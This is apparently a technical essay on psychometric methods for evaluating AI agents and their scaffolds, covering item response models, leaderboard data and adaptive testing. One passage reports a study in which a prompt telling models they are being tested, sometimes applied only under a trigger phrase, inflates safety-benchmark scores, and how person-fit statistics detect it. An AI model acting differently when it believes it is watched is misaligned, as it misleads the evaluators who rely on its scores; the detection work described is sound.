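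Evaluators of language models often have thousands of tasks but only a few dozen systems, the reverse of what exam boards typically have, and the number of systems limits how well they can estimate each task's difficulty. The information formula works for difficulty too. If 30 systems attempt a Rasch task and their abilities are known, the standard error of the task's difficulty is at least 0.37 logits. If all 30 are three logits above the task, the standard error is 0.86, and a 95% interval is more than three logits wide. The difficulties of easy tasks are therefore especially uncertain when most of the systems are strong. Zhou, Huang and colleagues included four weaker models partly for this reason.

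Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how serious these problems are. They used task parameters and abilities from six widely used suites to generate artificial results from three versions of the theory, so they knew the true values. They then fitted these results with four estimation methods, including the neural one behind PSN-IRT. Across 18,000 simulation conditions, the classical methods sometimes failed on large suites. The methods that could handle large suites sometimes gave unreliable task parameters and system rankings when there were few systems or their abilities did not follow a normal distribution. Real leaderboards often have both problems, since developers submit many similar strong systems and a few much weaker ones.

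A task can also appear unusually discriminating largely by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating tasks of a suite using one half, and re-estimated those tasks' discrimination using the other. On AdvBench, a suite of harmful requests, the tasks kept only 28% of their discrimination. Adding priors that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) also uses priors, because fitting all abilities and difficulties directly is fragile when the table is unbalanced.

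Repeated runs cannot replace additional systems. Takayama and Shimizu note that querying the same model again reduces the noise in its results but does not add an independent test-taker. If a task is easy for a model because its training data included the solution, every run will reflect that same advantage.

According to Bulut, Jiang and colleagues found that 30 systems are too few to recover task parameters well, and they advise evaluators to simulate from their own fitted model. For an evaluator of scaffolds, such a check could work as follows:

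1. Fit the model to the real table and treat the estimated abilities and difficulties as true.
2. Add a known gain, such as 0.5 logits, to a copy of the baseline system.
3. Generate a new table of passes and failures with the same systems, tasks, numbers of runs and empty cells.
4. Fit the model to the new table and compare its estimates with the known values.
5. Repeat this a few hundred times, and count how often the estimated gain is close to 0.5.

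Bulut ran a similar simulation for leaderboards with 27 or 54 runs. The estimated difficulties had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones, and the estimated abilities had a correlation of 0.99. These results are much more encouraging than those of Jiang and colleagues, but Bulut's model estimates only a difficulty for each task, not a discrimination, and the simulated abilities were normally distributed. A check like this also assumes that the model has the right form. To test that assumption on the real results, the evaluator can hide some cells of the table, fit the model to the rest and see how well it predicts the hidden ones.

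With few systems, the Rasch model is often the safer choice because it has the fewest parameters to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found little benefit from adding guessing rates and upper limits to the two-parameter model, even with up to 192 models. A four-parameter fit to 12 models, as in PSN-IRT, is therefore better suited to describing whole suites than to judging individual tasks.

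### Partial credit and probabilities

*Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (2023) suggests the graded response model for results that aren't simply pass or fail. This model gives each task a separate difficulty for every score level, so a task with three checks has one difficulty for meeting at least one check, another for at least two and a third for all three. Partial credit may not help much when the baseline is near the ceiling. If a pass already requires all three checks, it only adds levels that are easier than a pass, but measuring a strong system requires harder ones, such as an additional check on code quality.

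Probabilities can show improvement on questions a model already answers correctly. On multiple-choice questions, some models output a probability for each option. If a scaffold raises the probability of the correct option from 80% to 95%, a model that always picks the most likely option will be right both times, so pass/fail scoring misses the gain. Takayama and Shimizu combined such probabilities with ordinary pass/fail results in a single two-parameter model. In their simulations, adding systems with probabilities improved the task estimates more than adding systems with only pass/fail results, partly because Takayama and Shimizu generated the probabilities with less noise.

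Their method assumes that a model's reported probability equals its average pass rate, which may not be true. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared reported probabilities with pass/fail results on questions about cultural knowledge, and the pass/fail results predicted held-out answers better. It attributes this to the probabilities being noisy and poorly calibrated. Such probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models and for models that reason before they answer. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is the share of repeated runs that pass.

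### When one ability is not enough

All the formulas above give each system a single ability, so a scaffold can only raise or lower its performance on every task at once. This can be misleading, for example on safety suites. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate two-parameter item response model to each of eight safety suites, then looked for common factors behind the abilities of the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation and three explained 77%. They interpret the three as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and caution about requests that are harmful only in context.

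Some of the suites reward opposite behaviour. Models that did well on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, also tended to do well on the similar SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89). But they tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. A prompt that makes a model refuse more often could therefore raise its scores on the first two suites and lower its score on the third, and an average over all three might hide both changes.

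The study also measured the effect of such a prompt, which told the model that it was being tested and should be as cautious as possible. On HarmBench, the prompt raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 logits when it applied to every request. When it applied only to the model's weakest category of harm or to requests with a trigger phrase, the gain was 0.24 to 0.35 logits. An evaluator who saw only the smaller figures might wrongly conclude that the prompt had a slight effect on all requests rather than a large effect on a few.

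A person-fit statistic can detect this. It compares a system's passes and failures with the pattern expected at its estimated ability and flags, for example, a system that fails easy tasks while passing hard ones. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, it flagged 90% of the runs in which the prompt applied to one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of those in which it applied to everything. A scaffold that helps with one kind of task could produce a similar mismatch. However, if a system fails only three or four tasks in a suite, there is very little pattern to examine.

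## Separating the scaffold's contribution from the model's

An ability estimate describes a whole system, so it doesn't show how much of an agent's success comes from the language model and how much from the scaffold. Public leaderboards contain results for hundreds of model and scaffold combinations. An evaluator can use these results to estimate the separate contributions, but only if many of the models were tested in several scaffolds and many of the scaffolds were tested with several models.

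### Three parts of one ability

Bulut splits the ability of an agent into three parts:

ability = model part + scaffold part + pair part

The agent's chance of passing a task then depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty, as in the Rasch model. Suppose the model part is 2.0 logits, the scaffold part is 0.5 and the pair part is −0.2. These add up to an ability of 2.3, so the agent passes a task of difficulty 0 about 91% of the time.

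The model part reflects how well the model does on average across scaffolds. It is not the model's ability without a scaffold. Adding 1 to every model part and subtracting 1 from every scaffold part leaves all the predictions unchanged, so only differences between models or between scaffolds have a meaning. To estimate a scaffold's lift, an evaluator also needs results from a plain harness. For a given model, the lift in logits is

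(scaffold part − plain harness's part) + (pair part with the scaffold − pair part with the plain harness)

Unlike the first bracket, the second depends on the model, so a scaffold with a good average can still be a poor choice for a model whose second bracket is negative.

The pair part combines the interaction between model and scaffold with other differences between runs. A scaffold may suit one family of models, perhaps because its developers tuned it for them. But two runs with the same labels may also use different versions of the scaffold or allow different numbers of attempts, and results vary by chance. Bulut found signs of these other causes on SWE-bench Verified. When an earlier run of the same pair was available, the 95% interval for a new run contained that run's ability only 58% of the time. The pair part therefore overstates how much models and scaffolds interact.

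None of the three parts is a causal effect, because teams choose their models and scaffolds together. A team that builds a good scaffold may also have early access to a good model.

### Fitting the additive form

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) adds a model ability to a scaffold ability, without a separate term for each model-scaffold pair. It uses results from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, a suite of tasks on making programs run faster. The same agent rarely appears on several leaderboards, but the same model or scaffold often does, and this overlap makes it possible to put all four suites on one scale.

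The method was tested by hiding all the results of some agents and predicting which tasks each would pass. Each hidden agent's model and scaffold appeared in other agents, but never together. Predictions were scored by the chance that a randomly chosen pass had a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified, the additive form scored 0.930. Predicting from each task's average pass rate alone scored 0.852, and an item response model that had seen all the results scored 0.949.

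Ge and colleagues also compared the sum with seven other ways of combining the two abilities. One, which gave each model its own sensitivity to scaffolds, scored 0.939, the same as the plain sum. They conclude that the two abilities add up without interaction between particular models and scaffolds.

However, this is a weak test of additivity. A rule that takes the larger of the two abilities scored 0.937, even though it implies that a scaffold makes no difference to a model whose ability is higher than the scaffold's. The measure mostly depends on telling easy tasks from hard ones, so it hardly changes when the estimate for an agent is somewhat wrong. SWE-bench Pro and GSO also provide no evidence of additivity, because each used a single scaffold for all models. Ge and colleagues warn that the independence may not last as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds.

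### How the variance divides

Bulut tested the additive form by adding the pair part and checking whether the fit improved. The model also estimates how much each part varies between agents. These are the shares of the total variance in ability, with 95% intervals where Bulut gives them:

| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 crossed runs | 81% (54–93%) | 14% (2–39%) | 5% (2–14%) |
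| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% (82–93%) | 8% (4–14%) | 4% (2–6%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 crossed runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is the least reliable because 93 of the 111 models on SWE-bench Verified appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds run only one model. When a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, the data can't separate their effects, so the estimated contribution of each depends on the statistical assumptions. To get the crossed runs, Bulut repeatedly removed every run whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold ran only one model. This left 10 models and 10 scaffolds, which is why the intervals in the second row are so wide. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is much better for separating the two effects, since 29 of its 55 models appear in more than one scaffold and most runs made five attempts per task.

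Removing the part specific to each model-scaffold pair made the fit much worse on both suites, so the effects of model and scaffold are not strictly additive, though treating them that way is a fair approximation. For new pairings of models and scaffolds that Bulut had seen only in other runs, the predicted pass rate was off by an average of 7.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. But averaging the same model's other runs did about as well, with errors of 7.2 and 4.9 points, so knowing the scaffold added little. At a 95% baseline, even a 4.1-point error is most of the 5 points left to gain. Leaderboard data can suggest which scaffolds to try, but an evaluator still needs a paired comparison to tell whether one helps.

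A few bad files can distort these estimates. Bulut dropped two runs whose task results contradicted their reported scores. One was a Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported score of 69.6% but every task marked as a failure. Including both runs would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67, because a strong model that fails every task looks like a very poor match for its scaffold. Only 41 of the original 168 runs had a reported score, so similar errors in the others could have gone unnoticed.

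### Scaffold rankings that change with the model

Liu and colleagues, whose tests could not distinguish neighbouring entries on SWE-bench Verified, reached a less reassuring conclusion from the same leaderboard. They looked for cases where two scaffolds had each run the same two models, and compared the difference between the scaffolds' scores on one model with the difference on the other. If each scaffold added the same amount to any model's score, the two differences would be about equal.

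EPAM's coding agent passed 95 more tasks than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more with Claude 4 Sonnet. The interaction between scaffold and model is the difference between these gaps, 44 tasks. Six of the nine interactions tested remained significant after Holm's correction. In two of them, the order of the scaffolds reversed. EPAM's agent beat both Agentless and AutoCodeRover with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but lost to both with GPT-4o.

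These two reversals are not independent, because both rely on the same two EPAM results. One of those results is also unstable, since EPAM's three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Liu and colleagues used the average, 263, which puts EPAM only 9 tasks ahead of Agentless. If they had used only the lowest submission, EPAM would have scored below Agentless with both models. The statistical tests allow for chance in the choice of tasks, but not for differences this large between runs or versions.

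Liu and colleagues also fitted an additive formula to 20 average scores from 10 scaffolds and 7 models, and it explained 98.9% of the variance. This is weaker evidence for additivity than it appears, because the formula has 16 adjustable numbers and would explain about 79% of the variance on average even if the scores were random.

The two accounts agree more than they seem to, because a small pair variance is enough to reverse many scaffold rankings. If the effects follow normal distributions, the chance that two scaffolds rank in opposite orders on two randomly chosen models is arccos(*r*)/π, where *r* is the scaffold variance divided by the sum of the scaffold and pair variances. For the crossed runs on SWE-bench Verified, Bulut estimates a scaffold variance of 0.85 and a pair variance of 0.31, which gives a chance of about 24%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the chance is about 26%.

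Rankings of models are more stable than rankings of scaffolds because models differ more. Replacing the scaffold variance with the model variance of 5.11 gives an 11% chance that two models change places between two scaffolds. Bulut observed such a swap in 2 of 15 comparisons. An evaluator can therefore usually trust a ranking of models obtained with another scaffold, but should be much more careful about using a ranking of scaffolds obtained with another model.

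The scaffold's effect on model rankings also varies by suite. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 runs from nine suites and estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models, where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates range from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing suite, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. Even with infinitely many similar tasks, the reliability of the model ranking on Online-Mind2Web would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the uncertainty comes from having tried only two scaffolds.

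### Running the same scaffolds on several models

A controlled study avoids much of the confusion in leaderboard data by running every scaffold with every model. Starace did this on GAIA, the suite of general-assistant questions, with three scaffolds and five models. Each combination attempted 139 questions three times. In the first planning design, a planner sets the next steps, an actor carries them out and a rater checks the answer. In the second, the model writes a complete plan and then executes it. These are the scores on the 86 harder questions, without the runs that the software defect spoiled:

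| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

A statistical test clearly rejected the hypothesis that the scaffolds have the same effect on every model. The two planning designs give the cleanest comparison, because ReAct had different tools. Haiku scored 26 points higher with the rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher without it, and neither interval includes zero. The two models also favor opposite designs when the spoiled runs count as failures. These results are better evidence of a real interaction between model and scaffold than the leaderboard reversals, since one person ran all the combinations on the same questions with the same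 two scaffolds.

A rough calculation from the log-odds of these 15 scores gives shares of 66% for the model, 12% for the scaffold and 22% for the pair. The pair share is much larger than Bulut's because Starace's five models are closer together in ability. The pair effects themselves are not much larger, with a standard deviation of about 0.44 logits, compared with 0.31 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 0.56 in the crossed runs on SWE-bench Verified.

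Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This held for the three Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus already scored above 80% with every scaffold on the easier questions, so a ceiling effect may explain its small gap there.

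Another controlled study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), found almost no scaffold effect. The researchers built a test system called Corral and used it for more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, including molecular simulation and the identification of unknown ions. They paired GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B with two scaffolds. The choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance in success, compared with 41.4% for the models' reasoning ability, estimated from separate test questions.

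However, the two scaffolds differed only in how the model wrote its output. In one, it writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single stream of text, and in the other, it makes tool calls in a structured format. The tools and the rest of the system were identical. The 1.5% therefore measures the effect of changing how a model expresses its actions, and gives little reason to expect the same effect from a scaffold that adds a planner, a memory or a skill file. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone can't repair the weaknesses they found in the agents' reasoning, but this comparison is too narrow to support that claim.

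### Why a small share can hide a large effect

Suppose half of all runs use a scaffold that raises the pass rate from 95% to 97.5%. The two pass rates are each 1.25 points from their average, so the variance between them is 0.0125², or about 0.00016. A single pass/fail result has a variance of 0.9625 × 0.0375, or about 0.036. The scaffold therefore explains about 0.4% of the variance in results, even though it prevents half the failures.

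Bulut's shares describe variance in ability, so chance in single results doesn't shrink them in this way, but they depend on which models are in the data. Between the full set of SWE-bench Verified runs and the crossed runs, the scaffold variance fell only from 1.19 to 0.85, while the model variance rose from 1.66 to 5.11. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the scaffold share in the crossed runs would have been 30% instead of 14%. Adding a few very weak models to a leaderboard would therefore make its scaffolds look less important, even if the scaffolds stayed the same.

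Comparing variances also exaggerates differences because variances are in squared units. In the crossed runs, the model variance is six times the scaffold variance, but the model standard deviation is only about 2.5 times the scaffold standard deviation.

For someone choosing a scaffold, the typical gap between two scaffolds on the same model is more useful than their share of the variance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the scaffold variance is 0.22 and the pair variance is 0.10. The difference between two randomly chosen scaffolds therefore has a variance of 2 × (0.22 + 0.10) = 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.8 logits. At a 95% baseline, a gain of 0.8 logits would raise the pass rate to 97.7% and prevent more than half of the failures, even though the scaffold and pair variances together make up only 12% of the variance in ability. Some of that gap is chance, because the pair variance includes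 differences between runs.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 evaluations of six models on four safety suites, in which the type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in results. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the average score by less than 1 point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). Map-reduce splits a question into parts, answers them in separate model calls, and combines the answers. Most of those calls don't receive the multiple-choice options.

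Even the 7.3-point figure doesn't show larger changes in opposite directions. On questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer who concluded from the 0.5% that the scaffold didn't matter would have been badly wrong about both models.

### Scaffolds that help with only some kinds of task

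The three-part formula still assigns an agent a single ability score for all tasks. But a skill for filling in PDF forms might help a great deal with forms and do nothing for other work. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, which occurs when two groups with the same general ability have different chances of passing a particular task. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) applies the idea to families of language models. An evaluator can apply it to a scaffold by treating the model with the scaffold as one group and the same model without it as the other.

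Hardy and colleagues put the probability at 84% that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. A scaffold may therefore change which tasks an agent passes while leaving its total score about the same. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the first steps of earlier successful runs. One or two steps improved success at building machine-learning models of materials, but agents identifying ions or molecules improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

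An invented example shows what a single ability would miss. A model attempts 80 ordinary tasks and 20 tasks with PDF forms:

| | Ordinary tasks | PDF forms | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the skill | 76 of 80 (95%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 88% |
| With the skill | 76 of 80 (95%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 94% |
| Prediction from a single gain in ability | 98% | 78% | 94% |

The last row assumes that the skill multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every task. A factor of about 2.4 gives the right total, but it predicts a gain on ordinary tasks that didn't happen and underestimates the gain on forms. An office that relied on this factor would undervalue the skill if it handled only forms, and would install it without benefit if it handled none.

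To test for such a pattern, an evaluator can:

1. Sort the tasks into kinds before seeing any results, using what the scaffold is supposed to help with.
2. Run every task with and without the scaffold, several times if possible.
3. Fit a logistic regression with a separate term for each task, a term for the scaffold and a term for the scaffold on the chosen kind of task. The task terms account for differences in difficulty.
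4. Check whether the last term differs reliably from zero, resampling whole tasks to get its interval. If there are several kinds, apply Holm's correction.
5. Repeat the test on new tasks if the results suggested the grouping.

When there are few failures, a simpler check is whether the fixes are concentrated in one group. In the example, the model failed 12 tasks without the skill, 8 of which involved forms. Suppose the skill fixed only six tasks, all involving forms, and broke nothing. If the fixes were spread at random among the 12 failures, the chance that all six would be form tasks is C(8, 6)/C(12, 6) = 28/924, or about 3%. This is reasonable evidence that the skill helps more with forms, although 20 form tasks are too few to say how much more.

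Comparing gains in percentage points is risky here because different kinds of task may have different headroom. Starace tested the prediction that writing a plan first helps more on questions with attached documents. For each model and difficulty level, Starace subtracted the gain over ReAct on other questions from the gain on document questions. Only one of the ten results supported the prediction, and four contradicted it. But on the harder questions, Gemini and GPT-5.5 had already answered every document question correctly with ReAct. Planning could not improve on that, so any gain on the other questions would make planning look less helpful on document questions. The study also had only 16 document questions in total.

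Logistic regression doesn't remove this problem. If the base model already scores near the maximum on one kind of task, the evaluator needs harder examples of that kind before concluding that the scaffold helps only on other kinds.

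## Choosing tasks adaptively

Even when a suite includes some hard tasks, most of a strong model's runs are on easy ones, which reveal little about its ability. An adaptive test chooses each task based on the results so far, so a pass usually leads to a harder task and a failure to an easier one. If the evaluator has an item bank (a stock of tasks with estimated difficulties), a few dozen runs can often replace several hundred. The method needs some changes before it can measure the gain from a scaffold, because the model may be given different tasks with the scaffold than without it.

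### How an adaptive test works

*Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Weiss, 2011) traces adaptive testing back to Alfred Binet's 1905 intelligence test. The examiner started at a level that seemed to suit the child, then looked for a level at which the child answered every question correctly and one at which the child answered none correctly. In Weiss's example, the examiner asks only 60 of the 210 questions in the bank.

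The computerised version uses item response theory in place of the examiner's judgement:

1. Start from a prior, a rough idea of the system's ability before any results.
2. Pick the unused task that gives the most information at the current ability estimate. In the Rasch model, this is the task whose difficulty is closest to the estimate.
3. Run the system on that task and score the result.
4. Update the estimate and its standard error, using the prior and all the results so far.
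5. Return to step 2 until the standard error reaches a target set in advance.

Suppose the evaluator expects an ability of about 2 logits, with a standard deviation of 1, and the bank has one task at every tenth of a logit. The first four tasks might go like this:

| Task | Difficulty | Result | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.0 | pass | 2.40 | 0.90 |
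| 2 | 2.4 | pass | 2.74 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2.7 | fail | 2.44 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 2.5 | pass | 2.70 | 0.71 |

The fourth task has a difficulty of 2.5 because the system has already attempted the one at 2.4. Each result moves the estimate less than the one before. After 41 tasks from this bank, the standard error would be about 0.34. It would be 0.3 if the bank had enough tasks close to the estimate, but the later tasks are further away.

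Without a prior, a test needs 45 tasks if the system passes half of them, and 124 tasks for the same precision if it passes 90% (Linacre, 2006, *Computer Adaptive Tests (CAT), Item Selection, Standard Errors and Stopping Rules*). The same formula gives 234 tasks at a pass rate of 95%. Tests for people often aim for a success rate of 70% or 80%, because failing half the questions is unpleasant, which makes them about 20% to 60% longer than tests that aim for 50%. An evaluator of language models can aim for 50%.

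### Savings on question suites

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used adaptive tests to follow language models through pretraining. They fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on six question suites. They then tested six other language models, each at 61 to 94 points during pretraining, and compared the adaptive tests with random samples of questions.

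The first three rows below show how much a model's rank differed between two suites that test the same capability. The last three show how much scores fluctuated between successive points in training, relative to their overall change. Lower is better for both.

| Measure | Questions per suite | Random, scored by accuracy | Random, scored by ability | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
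| Rank error | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Rank error | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Noise | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Noise | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Noise | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Scoring by ability, which gives more weight to questions that discriminate well, produces most of the improvement in ranking, while choosing questions adaptively produces most of the reduction in noise. The lower noise matters more for testing a scaffold, because the evaluator is looking for a small difference between two similar systems.

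Adaptive selection also avoided most faulty questions, which tend to have low discrimination. On the general-knowledge suite MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

ATLAS, a system that Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, applies the method to finished models. They estimated the question parameters from more than 3,000 models, after dropping questions that over 95% of the models answered correctly. ATLAS starts every model at an ability of 0 and stops at a chosen standard error, with a minimum of 30 questions and a maximum of 500. These are the average errors with a target of 0.1, measured against results on the whole bank:

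| Suite | Questions asked | Error in ability | Error in ability, 100 random questions | Error in accuracy | Error in accuracy, 100 random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |

ATLAS needed only 41 of the 5,600 questions in the HellaSwag bank to estimate a model's ability. But when Li and colleagues converted the ability estimates back into accuracy, the errors were about as large as those from 100 random questions. An error of 2 to 5 points is acceptable for placing a model among thousands of others, but it could be most or all of the 5 points that a scaffold can add to a 95% baseline.

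The calculated standard errors may also be too small. If errors are normally distributed with a standard error of 0.1, the average absolute error should be about 0.08. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, it was almost twice that. An evaluator who stops testing at a set precision should therefore check the actual error on systems with full results.

### Replaying coding agents' results

Adaptive tests could save more money on coding agents, because a single run on one task can cost several dollars. Bulut simulated such tests from the published results of SWE-bench Verified. For each agent, Bulut estimated the task difficulties from other agents' results, chose tasks one at a time by the nearest-difficulty rule, and looked up whether the agent had passed. The table shows how closely the resulting abilities correlated with those from all 500 tasks:

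| Tasks | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With 25 adaptively chosen tasks, the predicted pass rate on the full suite was off by 3.2 percentage points on average. With 25 random tasks scored by the same statistical model, it was off by 4.8 points, and when Bulut used the share of those random tasks that the agent passed, it was off by 7.0 points. More than half of the improvement from 7.0 to 3.2 therefore came from the statistical model, which an evaluator can use without choosing tasks adaptively.

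A correlation of 0.98 is easier to reach when agents' scores range as widely as these did, from under 1% to 79%. Telling such different agents apart is much easier than detecting the effect of a scaffold. Even if an agent passes half of its 25 tasks, the standard error of its ability is about 0.4 logits, and the difference between two independent tests has a standard error of 0.57. A scaffold that halves the failures at a high baseline adds only about 0.7 logits, so a test this short would often miss it. *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers by Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), warns that telling apart models of similar ability may take almost the full suite.

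A better prior can save a few more runs. For 30 agents on the same suite, Ge and colleagues predicted each agent's ability from other agents that shared its model or scaffold. Before any tests, this prediction was off by 0.79 logits on average. Estimates that started from a vague prior and used random tasks needed about 10 runs to reach the same accuracy, but the better prior's advantage had disappeared by about 40 tasks.

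### Why selection does not add headroom

Adaptive selection changes which tasks in the bank a system attempts, but it cannot make those tasks harder. If the hardest tasks are three logits below the system's ability, reaching a standard error of 0.3 logits takes about 246 tasks of that difficulty, compared with 45 well-matched tasks, and the bank may not have that many. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, where Claude Opus 5 failed only four of 642 tasks, an adaptive test would soon run out of hard tasks and have to use ones the model almost always passes.

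Adaptive selection helps when informative tasks are present but rare. Hofmann and colleagues found that during the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions stopped improving, while its ability measured on 500 adaptively chosen questions kept rising. HellaSwag evidently still had questions hard enough to show the improvement, but a random sample contained too few of them.

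They also point out that questions none of the original models answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test would quickly give these questions to a stronger new model, but it could not rank them by difficulty. The evaluator would need results from other strong systems to do that.

Before starting, the evaluator can add up the information the bank provides at the baseline's ability and at the ability expected with the scaffold. *SecProbe* (2026), a system for testing coding agents on security repairs, uses a similar calculation to find ability levels that many agents have but few tasks measure well. It then generates new tasks for those levels.

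### One sequence for both conditions

The simplest way to measure what a scaffold adds is to give each condition its own adaptive test and subtract one ability estimate from the other. Psychologists measure change in a person this way, and *Adaptive measurement of individual change* (2008) reports that the method works equally well across the whole range of ability, and better than fixed tests. An evaluator of scaffolds can instead reuse the same tasks in both conditions and keep the comparison paired, because a model in a fresh environment does not remember the first test as a person might.

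With separate tests, an early lucky pass may send one condition to harder tasks than the other. The comparison then depends on whether the estimated difficulties are right for this particular model. To avoid this, the evaluator can run both conditions through one shared sequence:

1. Start both ability estimates from the same prior.
2. For each unused task, calculate how much information it would add at each of the two estimates.
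3. Pick the task that would leave the smallest value of 1/*I*₀ + 1/*I*₁, where *I*₀ is the total information without the scaffold and *I*₁ the total with it.
4. Run both conditions on that task, in random order, and update both estimates.
5. Stop when 1/*I*₀ + 1/*I*₁ reaches a target set in advance.

In the Rasch model, when the two totals are equal and the estimates are less than about 2.6 logits apart, the best task is halfway between them. The variance of the estimated gain is approximately

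1/*I*₀ + 1/*I*₁ − 2*C*

where *C* is the covariance of the errors in the two ability estimates. With separate tasks, *C* is about zero. With shared tasks it is usually positive, because a model may find a particular task unusually easy or hard whether or not it has the scaffold. If *I*₀ and *I*₁ both equal *I*, the variance becomes 2(1 − *ρ*)/*I*. Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two results on the same task, after allowing for ability and difficulty. The stopping rule ignores *C*, so the gain will usually be more precise than the target.

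For example, suppose the baseline has an ability of 3.0 and the scaffold adds 0.7 logits. On tasks with a difficulty of 3.35, the model passes about 41% without the scaffold and 59% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the evaluator needs a standard error of 0.7/2.8 = 0.25. That takes about 132 shared tasks if *ρ* is 0, and 66 if it is 0.5. If the tasks were three logits below the baseline, where the model passes 95% without the scaffold, the evaluator would need about 1,030 of them, even with perfectly known difficulties and a *ρ* of 0.

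A prior can bias the estimated gain. Using the same prior for both conditions pulls their ability estimates together and makes the gain look smaller. A prior like that of Ge and colleagues would instead add the scaffold's average effect with other models to the estimated gain before the test begins. The evaluator can use a prior to choose tasks but leave it out of the final estimates, which will be finite as long as each condition has both passes and failures.

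Often the evaluator doesn't need to choose tasks during the test. The ceiling check has given a rough estimate of the baseline, so they can select a fixed list of tasks slightly above it and do new runs of both conditions on the whole list. In the example, tasks at 3.35 would still work well if the scaffold added 1.4 logits instead of 0.7, since the information per task with the scaffold would fall only from 0.24 to 0.19. With a fixed list, all the runs can also go in parallel, and the ordinary paired tests remain valid. Ling and colleagues list longer waiting times and poorer reproducibility among the drawbacks of choosing tasks during a test.

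Both methods concentrate on difficult tasks, so they could miss failures that a scaffold causes on easy ones. The evaluator should also run a random sample of easy tasks with and without the scaffold and report those results separately.

### When the scaffold changes the difficulties

The difficulties in an item bank usually come from systems without the scaffold under test. They still work if the scaffold makes every task easier by the same number of logits, since that is equivalent to a gain in ability. But a skill for PDF forms may make form tasks much easier and leave the others unchanged.

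Suppose the skill makes form tasks 2 logits easier, and the bare model passes half of all the tasks in the test. The estimated gain is about 0.3 logits if 20% of the tasks involve forms, and about 0.8 if half do. The nearest-difficulty rule selects tasks without regard to topic, so the share of form tasks, and with it the estimated gain, can vary from one test to the next.

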